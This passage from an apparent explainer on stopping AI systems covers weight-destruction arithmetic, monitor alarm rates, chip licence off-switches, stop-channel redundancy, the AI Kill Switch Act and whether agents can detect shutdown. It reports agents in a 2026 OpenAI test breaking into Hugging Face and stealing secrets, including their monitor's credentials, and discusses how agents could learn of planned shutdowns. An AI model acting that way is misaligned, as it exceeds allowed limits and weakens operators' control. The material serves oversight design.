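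Nobody knows whether the model has interests of its own. Storing it is cheap and lets people investigate this later, which seems a decent reason to store a harmless model rather than delete it. It is a poor reason to keep a model that could help someone kill people. Even if that model has interests, being kept might not serve them if it is stolen.

### Destroy now, or hold for 90 days

Suppose an alarm has led a company to stop a model. The operators have accounted for every copy and moved the weights to an offline store. They can destroy the weights today, or hold them for 90 days while investigators work, then destroy them if the alarm was genuine and restart the model if it was false. The following figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

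- The chance that the alarm is false, *f*, is 20 percent.
- Destroying a harmless model costs *V* = $1 billion in retraining and lost service.
- A dangerous model that gets out does *H* = $100 billion of harm.
- The chance that the weights get out during the 90 days, *s*, is 0.1 percent.

Destroying the weights now is a mistake only if the alarm was false, so the expected loss is *f* × *V* = 0.2 × $1 billion = $200 million. Holding them does harm only if the model is dangerous and escapes, so the expected loss is (1 − *f*) × *s* × *H* = 0.8 × 0.001 × $100 billion = $80 million. Holding is better by $120 million. If the chance of escape is 1 percent instead, the expected loss from holding is $800 million, and the company should destroy the weights at once.

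In general, holding is better as long as

*s* < *f* / (1 − *f*) × *V* / *H*.

The table gives the chance of escape at which the choice flips. Above it, the company should destroy the weights now.

| Chance of a false alarm | Flips at, if harm is $100 billion | Flips at, if harm is $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 190,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
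| 80% | 1 in 25 | 1 in 2,500 |

If the chance of escape is 0.1 percent and the harm would be $100 billion, the company should hold the weights if it puts the chance of a false alarm above about 9 percent. For the catastrophe in the right-hand column, holding the weights would require odds of 40,000 to 1 against escape, which few security teams could honestly promise. If the worst case is that severe, the company should destroy the weights unless it has strong reason to doubt the alarm.

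The calculation so far assumes that investigators always reach the right answer. Suppose instead that they have a 1 in 500 chance of clearing a dangerous model, which the company then restarts, causing the same $100 billion of harm. That adds $160 million to the cost of holding, for a total of $240 million, and makes destroying the model the better choice. But destroying a dangerous model also prevents people from learning from it. If that knowledge is worth $100 million, the cost of destroying rises by 0.8 × $100 million = $80 million, to $280 million, and holding is again the better choice. Because the result is so sensitive to these assumptions, the calculation is more useful for showing which number to argue about than for making the decision.

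The risk also grows with the length of the hold. A 0.1 percent risk every 90 days adds up to about 8 percent over twenty years, which is far too much for a model that is probably dangerous. An ordinary retired model under no suspicion is much less likely to be dangerous, so keeping it for decades can still make sense.

Anyone who favours destroying the weights immediately has to explain why storing them offline for 90 days is too dangerous when the company had been running them on many connected machines. Taking them offline should already have removed much of the risk. They can answer that the alarm has raised the estimate of the harm, but then the dispute is about how reliable the alarm is. If thieves already have a copy, destroying the company's copies won't get it back, and it deprives defenders of the model they most need to study.

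Anyone who favours holding has to explain what happens on day 90. The investigators will probably be fairly sure, not certain, and will ask for another month. Each extension seems minor by itself, and the owner would like the model back. Aviation regulators faced similar pressure after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. According to Perez, the US regulator's grounding order set no date for the fleet's return, and each aircraft could fly again only after receiving specified corrections. That rule kept unrepaired aircraft on the ground for as long as necessary, but holding a model that way carries a greater risk of theft, because a file is much easier to steal than an aircraft.

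Weights need a stricter rule, which the company should write before any alarm goes off. Under this rule, the company destroys the weights on day 90 unless people with no stake in the model have found that the alarm was false, or a court or agency has required a longer hold for a stated purpose. If the law requires preservation, the company can only try to lower the chance of escape.

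## Setting the trigger and deciding who may use it

The 90-day hold starts only after something has triggered a stop. A person can order the stop, a monitor can impose it automatically when it detects a sign of danger, or a dead man's switch can impose it when nobody renews the system's permission to run. A company takes a risk if it relies on only one of these triggers, because people may be asleep or unsure, monitors raise false alarms, and a dead man's switch can't react to anything that happens between renewals.

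### What an automatic alarm justifies

Suppose a company runs an agent a million times, and 1 run in 10,000 becomes an emergency. The company's monitor catches 90 percent of the emergencies and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the harmless runs.

- Of the 100 emergencies, the monitor catches 90.
- Of the 999,900 harmless runs, it flags 9,999.
- That makes 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are real. This is about 0.9 percent, or 1 in 112.

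A run that the monitor flags is about 90 times as likely to be an emergency as a run picked at random, but emergencies are so rare that even a flagged run is almost certainly harmless.

An automatic pause is still a reasonable response. It would interrupt about one run in a hundred. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the company spends about 19 hours checking alarms for every emergency it catches, which is worthwhile if an emergency means a break-in at another company.

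The same evidence would not justify destroying the model. Given the previous section's figures and a 99.1 percent chance that the alarm is false, holding the weights is better than destroying them, even if they are certain to escape.

Destruction therefore needs separate confirmation. If a second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it leaves 81 real emergencies and about 100 false alarms, so 45 percent of the confirmed alarms are real. A third such check raises this to about 99 percent. But each check also misses a tenth of the real emergencies that reach it, so after three checks the company has confirmed only 73 of the original 100. Requiring three checks would be a bad way to decide on a pause, but the missed emergencies matter less for destruction because the model can stay stopped while people keep investigating.

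It is hard to make the second check independent of the first. If the second check is another language model that reads the same log, it will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. An engineer who examines the affected machines is a better choice.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on what the agents are doing. If 1 run in 100 is an emergency, as might be true when a company tests its agents' hacking skills with the safeguards off, nearly half of the same monitor's alarms are real. Staff who have learned from ordinary work that alarms are usually false will take alarms from such a test too lightly.

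### How fast people act on an alarm

OpenAI's agents set off alarms well before they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI gives these dates in its August 2026 technical report on the incident (times are UTC).

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports probing inside OpenAI's research network; staff leave the test running |
| July 5 | A second alert follows the failure of a shared service; OpenAI takes the service offline |
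| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19, 12:03 | The monitoring tool reports unusual account activity |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and blocks new runs of the test |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that all work involving the model family has stopped |
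| July 25 | OpenAI ends all training and use of the main model involved and its derivatives |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family |

The first alert came two weeks before the break-in. Responders correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff wrongly advised that there was no need to stop the run. Probing a network must have looked normal for agents whose task was hacking. The responders also noticed the agents using a shared service as a message board, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of this in early July.

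On July 19, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first stops. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Finding the last version of the model family still running took another ten days. A company that measures its response time only up to the first stop would miss most of the delay.

OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule. Its monitors check the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) as well as their actions. OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

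The new rule rightly requires responders to have proof of safety before they let a run continue. When only 1 alarm in 112 is real, responders who needed proof of danger before pausing would hardly ever pause. If the rule had applied to the July 19 alert and responders had received the alert immediately, they would have had to pause the runs by about 12:33, roughly two hours before the agents read the secrets at 14:43.

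The rule is limited because the notification time is only a goal and the clock starts when a monitor notices the activity, which may be long after it began. The rule also leaves some doubt about what counts as a false positive. The June alert was accurate, but the responders misjudged how much it mattered. If "false positive" can mean "real, but normal for this kind of test", responders could dismiss the same alert again. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for.

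OpenAI is also building software that will end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond within a short period. A dangerous run would then stop even if the responder was asleep. This is a dead man's switch, and because it ends only a test run, triggering it by mistake does little harm.

### Permissions that expire

A company can send a stop command to its own servers, but not to chips that someone has stolen or moved to an unknown place. Even if the company knows where the chips are, whoever has them can block the command. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that an expiring licence is therefore the only reliable remote off-switch. The chip stops working when its licence expires, so blocking a renewal only makes it stop sooner.

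*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) has the most detailed design, and proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and has its own allowance of operations.

1. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero and the block refuses to work.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use.
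3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key. The number is different each time, so the owner can't use an old licence again.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops and the chip no longer computes correctly.

The chip holds only the public half of the key, which can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who takes the chip apart won't find the private half. To unlock the chip, the thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

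Nobody can buy such a chip yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical" and cites Petrie's own warning that new chips take years to design and longer to replace old ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says current chips may be able to enforce licences through updated firmware, the low-level software on a chip. Petrie, who had earlier proposed a firmware version, warns that a sophisticated physical attack at a single point could defeat it.

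A switch that can stop thousands of chips is itself a target. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how to prevent human hackers, or a misaligned AI trying to shut off other AI systems, from misusing it. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips. One who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, and one who cut the network could keep legitimate users from renewing their licences.

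Petrie proposes safeguards against each of these risks. The authorisers should keep encrypted backups of the keys in several places, so that no single attack destroys them all. Several independent parties should have to cooperate to sign a licence, and different batches of chips should use different keys, which limits what a thief gains. Licences should last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by hand.

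If three of five key holders must sign to keep the chips running, any three can keep them running by signing or shut them down by refusing, but no two can do either. The group can therefore also survive two corrupt or missing members.

A licence long enough to give engineers days to repair the network also lets a dangerous system run for days after the authorisers refuse to renew it. Chip licences are therefore too slow for an emergency such as the one on July 19, when the agents did their damage in hours. They are more useful for stolen chips, or for enforcing a stop that has already happened elsewhere. Petrie's blocks also don't distinguish between models, so an expired licence stops all the work on a chip. Anything that depends on that work needs a fallback, as with other fail-safe designs.

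So the objection doesn't defeat the idea, but it makes the choice of key holders as important as the circuits. Petrie leaves that choice open and suggests national regulators or the parties to an international agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) similarly proposes that a regulator or treaty body issue licences, so that it could pause large training runs after the chips had been sold. A government that buys such chips would have to trust the key holders not to shut down the ones its hospitals rely on during an unrelated dispute.

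### How many stop channels are enough

Any trigger needs a mechanism to carry out the stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that AI has no actual red button. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run on several computers. A company might therefore have one stop channel that ends the processes and another that can cut the power if the first fails.

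The benefit of the second channel depends on how often each channel fails and how often engineers test it. Suppose a channel breaks without anyone noticing at a rate of *λ* = 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years on average. Engineers test it every *T* years and repair any fault they find. At a time *t* after the last test, the chance that it has failed is about *λt*. An emergency can come at any moment between tests, so the average chance that the channel fails when needed is about *λT*/2.

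If either of two channels can stop the system, the stop fails only when both have broken. The chance that both have broken is (*λt*)², which averages (*λT*)²/3 over the period between tests. A company may instead use three channels and require two to agree, so that one faulty channel can't cause a spurious stop. The stop then fails if any of the three possible pairs of channels has broken, so the average chance of failure is three times as high, or (*λT*)².

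These formulas assume that the channels fail independently. Suppose instead that 10 percent of failures have a shared cause that disables all the channels at once, such as an expired administrator password that every channel uses. With several channels, this adds 0.1 × *λT*/2 to the chance of failure and makes independent failures slightly less common. The table gives the chance that a stop fails when somebody needs it.

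| Arrangement | Yearly test, independent | Monthly test, independent | Yearly test, 10% shared | Monthly test, 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Either of two | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 1,080,000 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 11,900 |
| Two of three | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 760 | 1 in 11,700 |

The million-to-one figure for two channels with monthly tests is too low because it leaves out the shared cause. Including that cause makes the chance of failure about 90 times as high, and the cause accounts for 99 percent of the total. Adding a third or fourth channel with the same password would barely reduce the risk. The company should give each channel its own password, and ideally its own machines and staff. Monthly testing still helps if the test would reveal the shared fault.

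An AI agent makes the problem worse because it might attack the channels deliberately. The formulas treat failures as accidents, which seldom coincide with an emergency. An agent with the right credentials could disable every channel it could reach just before the operators needed them, so one channel it can't reach is more useful than several it can. The agents in July obtained credentials for the sensors of the tool monitoring them, although OpenAI doesn't report that they used the credentials to switch anything off. OpenAI concluded that a company needs several independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation, and should expect models to attack the controls themselves.

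### What the law requires so far

A working stop channel is useless if nobody has the authority to use it. To find out what goes wrong in practice, Perez examined about 1,400 incidents in which AI had caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories classified the incidents independently, using a protocol he had fixed beforehand. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system.

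Perez also looked at cases where a system could have been stopped but wasn't. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional when the harm was informational, economic or societal, and mostly technical for physical harm and for agents. A law that names someone to stop an agent will therefore often fail unless it also requires the technical means of stopping it.

The 80 percent figure isn't the failure rate of off-switches. If somebody stops a system early, it may never cause enough harm to enter a collection of incidents, so the collection probably makes stops look rarer than they are. Whether a stop was possible is also a counterfactual judgement. Two language models may agree on it because they have learned similar assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two investigators who had examined the systems.

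Laws offer limited help in setting the trigger and deciding who may use it. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Perez complains that such provisions seldom specify who may stop the system and when, what counts as a safe state, how to deal with a system that evades the stop, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

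When the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to use a power from another field, an export-control directive. Perez notes that an executive order on frontier AI, signed a week earlier, doesn't identify anyone who may order a halt.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which the U.S. House of Representatives received on July 23, 2026, would create such a power. OpenAI had disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in two days earlier. The bill would cover companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million.

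In a drafting copy dated July 13, the U.S. House of Representatives bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, matched to the severity and urgency of the risk:

- slowing the system, restricting access to it or reducing its computing power;
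- disabling one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The department could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction and a system hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitor, so the government could act on some warning signs before anyone was hurt.

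A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and telemetry (the system's operating records), notify its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other forensic review. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

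The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The smallest company covered earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could not pay the higher penalty for long. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply.

The bill covers only the first step of an irreversible shutdown, which is stopping the system. It requires the company to keep the weights, so they may not be destroyed while the order lasts. The draft sets no test for lifting an order and no end date for preservation, whereas the exception for evidence in the Everalbum order had an end.

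The bill also may not have applied to the incident that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", while the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could reply that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which agents on the open internet have left. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the break-in fell under that exception. Congress could remove the doubt by covering any test that affects an outsider's systems.

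The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced it with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* quotes another Republican, Brett Guthrie, supporting a kill switch. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI after the November elections, found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final AI law should contain.

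People disagree about who should control the kill switch. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Senator John Kennedy wants the companies that own the models to control it, and no government. The companies know their systems and can act fastest, which is a good reason to let them stop a model. But they lose money whenever they stop one, so they shouldn't be the only ones with that power. A company and a government could each be able to order a stop. Letting either one destroy the weights on its own would be much riskier.

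### Dividing authority inside a company

A company can decide who may do what without waiting for Congress. The division below is one reasonable way to apply the arithmetic above.

| Action | Sufficient trigger | Who may order it | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a run | One alarm, a missed renewal or one employee's concern | Software or anyone on call | The responder who has checked the alarm |
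| Stop the system | Failure to establish in time that a severe alarm is false | The incident leader or a deputy, acting alone | People with no stake in the model's revenue |
| Destroy the weights | Independent confirmation of the danger, with no legal duty to preserve | Two people from separate organisations, acting together | Nobody |

The company should authenticate every order, because a stranger can forge one, but the check must be quick enough for the order to take effect in time. The company also needs deputies for the decision-makers in the first two rows, since an emergency can happen at night. The decision in the third row can usually wait until the right people are available.

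Managers can still undermine this arrangement by how they treat false alarms. With the earlier figures, a responder who pauses every flagged run will interrupt 111 harmless ones for each real emergency. If the company criticises responders for those interruptions, they will soon look for reasons to let a run continue. The company should treat needless pauses as part of the job, and investigate cases in which someone saw an alarm and left the system running.

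## Whether an AI can detect its own termination

People who order a stop know about it before the system does, if the system finds out at all. What it can find out depends on which of four things "detecting its own termination" means:

- detecting that a shutdown is coming;
- detecting the shutdown while it happens;
- detecting that it has ended;
- detecting, after a restart, that there was an interruption.

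An AI system cannot detect that it has ended, because it must be running to detect anything. What else it can detect about its termination depends on how it works and what information it receives. This is easiest to see in ordinary software.

### Ordinary programs

On Linux and similar operating systems, one program can send another a signal called SIGTERM, which requests that it exit. Programmers can write a handler for this signal, a piece of code that runs when the signal arrives. A database's handler might finish the current write, close its files and exit. A handler can also do nothing, or start a second copy of the program. SIGTERM is therefore a shutdown notice, and the program can respond to it for as long as the sender waits before forcing it to stop. Kubernetes, which many companies use to run online services, waits 30 seconds by default.

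If the program is still running after that, Kubernetes ends it with another signal, SIGKILL. The operating system acts on SIGKILL itself and never passes it to the program, so no handler can run. The operating system stops the program at whatever instruction it has reached and takes back its memory. Cutting the computer's power has the same effect on the program.

An operator can also freeze a program and let it continue later. The program executes nothing while frozen, but it can check the clock afterwards. If it reads the time every second, and one reading is 14:00:07 and the next is 16:30:12, it can infer a gap of about two and a half hours. The gap doesn't show whether someone froze the program, closed the laptop or changed the clock. If the operators restore an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer) with its old clock setting, the program finds no gap until it gets the time from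 another source.

### Language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the computer runs the text so far through the model's weights and gets a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model computes nothing between tokens, and it can use only the information in its input and what training left in its weights.

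A SIGTERM goes to the software that runs the model, so the model can react only if that software or the harness adds a message to its input. If an operator kills the process after the 400th token of a reply, the computer has calculated that token exactly as it would have if the reply had continued. Without such a message, the model also cannot detect a slowdown, one of the milder measures in the AI Kill Switch Act, because half the computing power produces the same tokens at half the speed.

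An agent can also fail to notice an interruption. Suppose an agent starts a set of software tests, and the operators pause it for six months before passing it the results. If the text is the same as it would have been after a one-second wait, the model calculates the same probabilities for its next token. The agent can discover the gap only if the harness timestamps messages or the agent checks the time itself, for instance by running a command that prints the date.

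An instance with no record of an interruption may still have been interrupted, because its past is text that somebody else can cut or replace. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by editing this text. The method cuts off a recording of an agent at work, adds a shutdown request and has a model write the next reply. The model doesn't need to have produced the earlier replies. In one part of the study, seven models each continued the same 50 recorded programming sessions.

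A model may have learned in training that companies retire their models, or that Anthropic withdrew two of its own in June 2026. It can use this general information to reason about its own shutdown, but the information doesn't include the date when a particular instance will be shut down.

An AI system may also have many parts, and one part can detect that another has stopped, though none remains to detect when the last one stops. For example, an agent working with a thousand others can notice that half of them have stopped responding. Similarly, the program in Lu's worst case, which reacts when an agent's signal stops, detects a termination that the agent itself can't.

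| What there is to detect | Ordinary program | Instance of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A coming shutdown | Yes, if it receives SIGTERM or can read a schedule | Yes, if something in its input points to one |
| The shutdown as it happens | Not if it is a forced kill | No |
| Having ended | No | No |
| A past interruption | Usually, from the clock | Only if its input contains a time or some other trace |

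### Death as a missing observation

A mathematical theory of intelligent agents leads to the same answer. AIXI is an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. It is far too demanding for any real computer, but researchers can prove things about it. At each step, the agent uses the whole history so far to choose an action, and the environment returns a percept (an observation together with a reward).

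The probabilities of all possible next percepts would normally add up to 1. In AIXI's predictions they can add up to less, because some of the programs it uses as hypotheses may never produce another percept, and no algorithm can weed all of those out. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proposed reading the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

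chance of death at this step = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts).

If a hypothesis gives one percept a 60 percent chance and the only other percept 30 percent, the remaining 10 percent is the chance that no percept comes, which the theory treats as the agent's death. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how this remainder can be assigned to an extra symbol outside the set of possible observations. The probabilities then sum to 1, but the symbol never appears in the agent's history. The agent is a function that turns a history ending in a percept into an action. Without a new percept it has no input and computes nothing more, so it cannot detect its own death, much as a Unix process cannot catch SIGKILL.

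The agent can't observe its death, but it can take the probability of death into account. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves as though death were a permanent state with a reward of zero, even if its designers never gave it any representation of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with two actions:

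- The safe action always pays 1.
- The risky action pays 2, but each time there is a 50 percent chance that everything ends before the payment.

The agent values a first-step reward at half its size, a second-step reward at a quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action.

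This caution depends on the rewards being positive. If every reward is negative, death's value of zero is the best result available, and Martin and colleagues show that the agent will choose certain death whenever it can. Adding the same amount to every reward normally does not change what an agent does, but here it can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the missing probability has to mean death. A hypothesis that stops making predictions may just leave the future unspecified. They suggest treating the shortfall as ignorance and assuming the worst future that the rules allow. In their example, the lowest possible reward is 1 per step. Filling in the missing steps with 1s leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises the risky action's value from 2/3 to 4/3, so the agent now prefers it.

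They add that they know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match the chance of death. This seriously limits the theory as a guide to real systems. It explains how an agent could plan around an event it can never observe, but it gives no reason to think that gaps in the agent's predictions will match its operators' plans to stop it.

### What survival teaches an agent

An agent that is still running has some evidence about how dangerous its world is. Suppose it starts with even odds between two hypotheses. In the safe world it never dies, and in the deadly world it has a 10 percent chance of dying at each step. The chance of surviving *n* steps is 1 in the safe world and 0.9 to the power *n* in the deadly one. By Bayes' rule, its belief in the deadly world after *n* steps is

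0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ).

After 20 steps, 0.9ⁿ is about 0.12, and the belief has fallen to 0.12 / 1.12, or about 11 percent.

| Steps survived | Belief in the deadly world | Estimated chance of dying at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

This reasoning is correct. If 100 agents start in each world, after 20 steps all 100 remain in the safe world and about 12 in the deadly one, so 11 percent of the survivors are in the deadly world. But those 12 agents still face a 10 percent risk at every step while estimating it at 1.1 percent, and the 88 agents whose experience would have corrected the estimate did not survive.

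Martin and colleagues prove a general version. For any dangerous world, AIXI also considers a twin world that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Surviving a risk always shifts the agent's belief towards the twin, and only its own death could shift it back. A shutdown notice doesn't, because it is no more likely in the dangerous world than in the twin, where nothing follows it. The notice can still raise the agent's estimate of the immediate danger if death usually follows such notices in the dangerous world. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it is following goes to zero, even if the real chance doesn't.

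The exception is risks the agent never takes. In an example from the same paper, one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. The agent never jumps, so its history is the same whether or not the fall would kill it, and it continues to believe that it might. Something similar should apply to an off switch. An agent that has broken the rules fifty times and is still running has good evidence that its operators won't use the switch, but an agent that has never given them a reason to use it learns little from its survival about whether they would.

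Past survival can badly mislead an agent that people are about to stop. The deadly world has a constant risk, like a machine that may break down on any day, but operators stop a system because of a decision or an alarm. Suppose the agent also considers a third hypothesis, that the operators have scheduled a stop for step 21, and starts with equal belief in all three. Survival through step 20 is just as likely under the scheduled stop as in the safe world, so surviving doesn't count against the scheduled stop. After 20 steps, the agent gives 47 percent to the safe world, 47 percent to the scheduled stop and 6 percent to the constant risk. It puts the chance of ending at the next step at about 48 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for the same history without the third hypothesis.

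Designers shouldn't assume that a language model will expect to keep running just because it has never been shut down. People know they will die, without having experienced death, because others have died. The human writing used to train a model likewise describes many programs that people switched off.

### When the deciding fact is not in the input

An agent can have the right hypotheses and still not know which one is true. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) proved a related result in *The Agent Knew*, a study of agents that act without authorization. They gave agents pairs of tasks that differed in a single fact, such as whether the owner of some data had approved its export. Until that fact appears in the agent's context (all the text it has received and produced so far), no monitor that reads only the context can distinguish the two tasks.

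Their lemma about authorization can be adapted to shutdown. Suppose two worlds have the same model, task, tools and random numbers for choosing tokens, but the operators will kill the instance after step 50 in only one of them.

1. At the first step, the model receives the same input in both worlds, so it produces the same output.
2. The tools receive the same requests and return the same results, so the input at the second step is also the same.
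3. This continues until something about the planned stop enters the input.
4. Before then, anything calculated from the context comes out the same in both worlds. That includes the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, because the context and the weights determine them completely.

A more intelligent model can't get around this, since intelligence only changes what the model calculates from the context. The original study's measurements agree with the lemma. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitors scored between 0.48 and 0.51 before the deciding fact appeared. After it appeared and an agent had finished reasoning about its next action, a simple readout of the agent's activations predicted an unauthorized action with a score of 0.94.

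The lemma applies only if the two worlds are identical up to that point, and an actual shutdown can leave traces well before it takes effect. If the operators revoke a credential first, the agent's next request that uses it fails. Other agents may stop answering. The agent's own conduct can also be a clue, because operators are much more likely to stop an agent that has just broken into another company, and the break-in is in its context. These clues can justify a confident prediction of shutdown, even though they don't reveal the decision directly.

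An agent may also look for signs of a planned shutdown, so hiding one depends mostly on controlling what the agent can access. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that a monitor which needs a missing fact must fetch it through a second channel, and the same is true of an agent with tools. If it can read the responders' messages or the calendar of planned maintenance, it can learn of the shutdown. OpenAI's agents accessed stored secrets in July, so an operator can't assume that internal messages are inaccessible to them.

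### The halting problem

Some writers connect the limits of shutdown to Alan Turing's proof, from the 1930s, that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, running forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the algorithm cannot exist.

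Rice's theorem extends this to almost any yes-or-no question about what a program does. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether an agent will ever act outside its allowed set of actions. It explains that *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had already applied the same reasoning to whether an AI would cause harm and whether people could contain it.

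The theorem rules out a perfect predictor of termination that works for every program, including the AI trying to predict its own termination. This is a weak restriction, because a predictor could still be right about most programs and answer "unknown" for the rest, which would be nearly as useful.

The theorem also covers only what a program does when nobody interferes, not whether someone can stop it from outside. A program that prints the number 1 forever will never halt by itself, but an operator can end it at once with SIGKILL. The operator can cut a program's power without predicting what it would have done. The theorem doesn't help a program predict the shutdown either, because that depends on the operator.

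It does pose an obstacle to certifying that an arbitrary AI will never interfere with its stop controls. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through every state, but Melo and colleagues argue that this would take a much larger computer than the one being checked. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims a stronger result, that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly expressive AI systems infallibly, completely and tractably, even over the class of all finite hardware configurations.

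These results concern arbitrary programs, which engineers don't have to build. Melo and colleagues propose building AI only from parts that provably halt, combined in ways that preserve that property. A single pass through an ordinary neural network provably halts because it is a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. The difficulty is with loops, which may run forever. A language model generates text until it produces an end token, which it isn't guaranteed to do, so the software cuts it off after a set number of tokens. An agent also needs a limit on its outer loop, in which the harness repeatedly calls the model.

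The simplest limit they describe is a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a goal that makes continuing ever less attractive:

value = reward for the result − cost of the time taken,

where the cost keeps growing until it exceeds any possible reward. If the best result is worth 1,000 points and the cost after *t* steps is e^(0.1*t*), the cost passes 1,000 at step 70. From then on, no result is worth the time.

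A counter in the harness is safer than a growing penalty because it ends the run whatever the model has learned. The penalty affects only a system that has learned to pursue a goal that includes it, and training doesn't guarantee this. The counter must also cover the whole system. If it covered only a single instance, the documentation agent from the start of this reference would pass a halting test every night, but the scheduler would start a new instance the next night with the count back at zero.

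Melo and colleagues say that a system which always halts may still be misaligned. Halting makes it possible in principle to check how the system behaves on every input, but in practice there are far too many inputs. Just 300 bits, or about 37 letters of plain text, have more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Whether a model can notice changes inside itself

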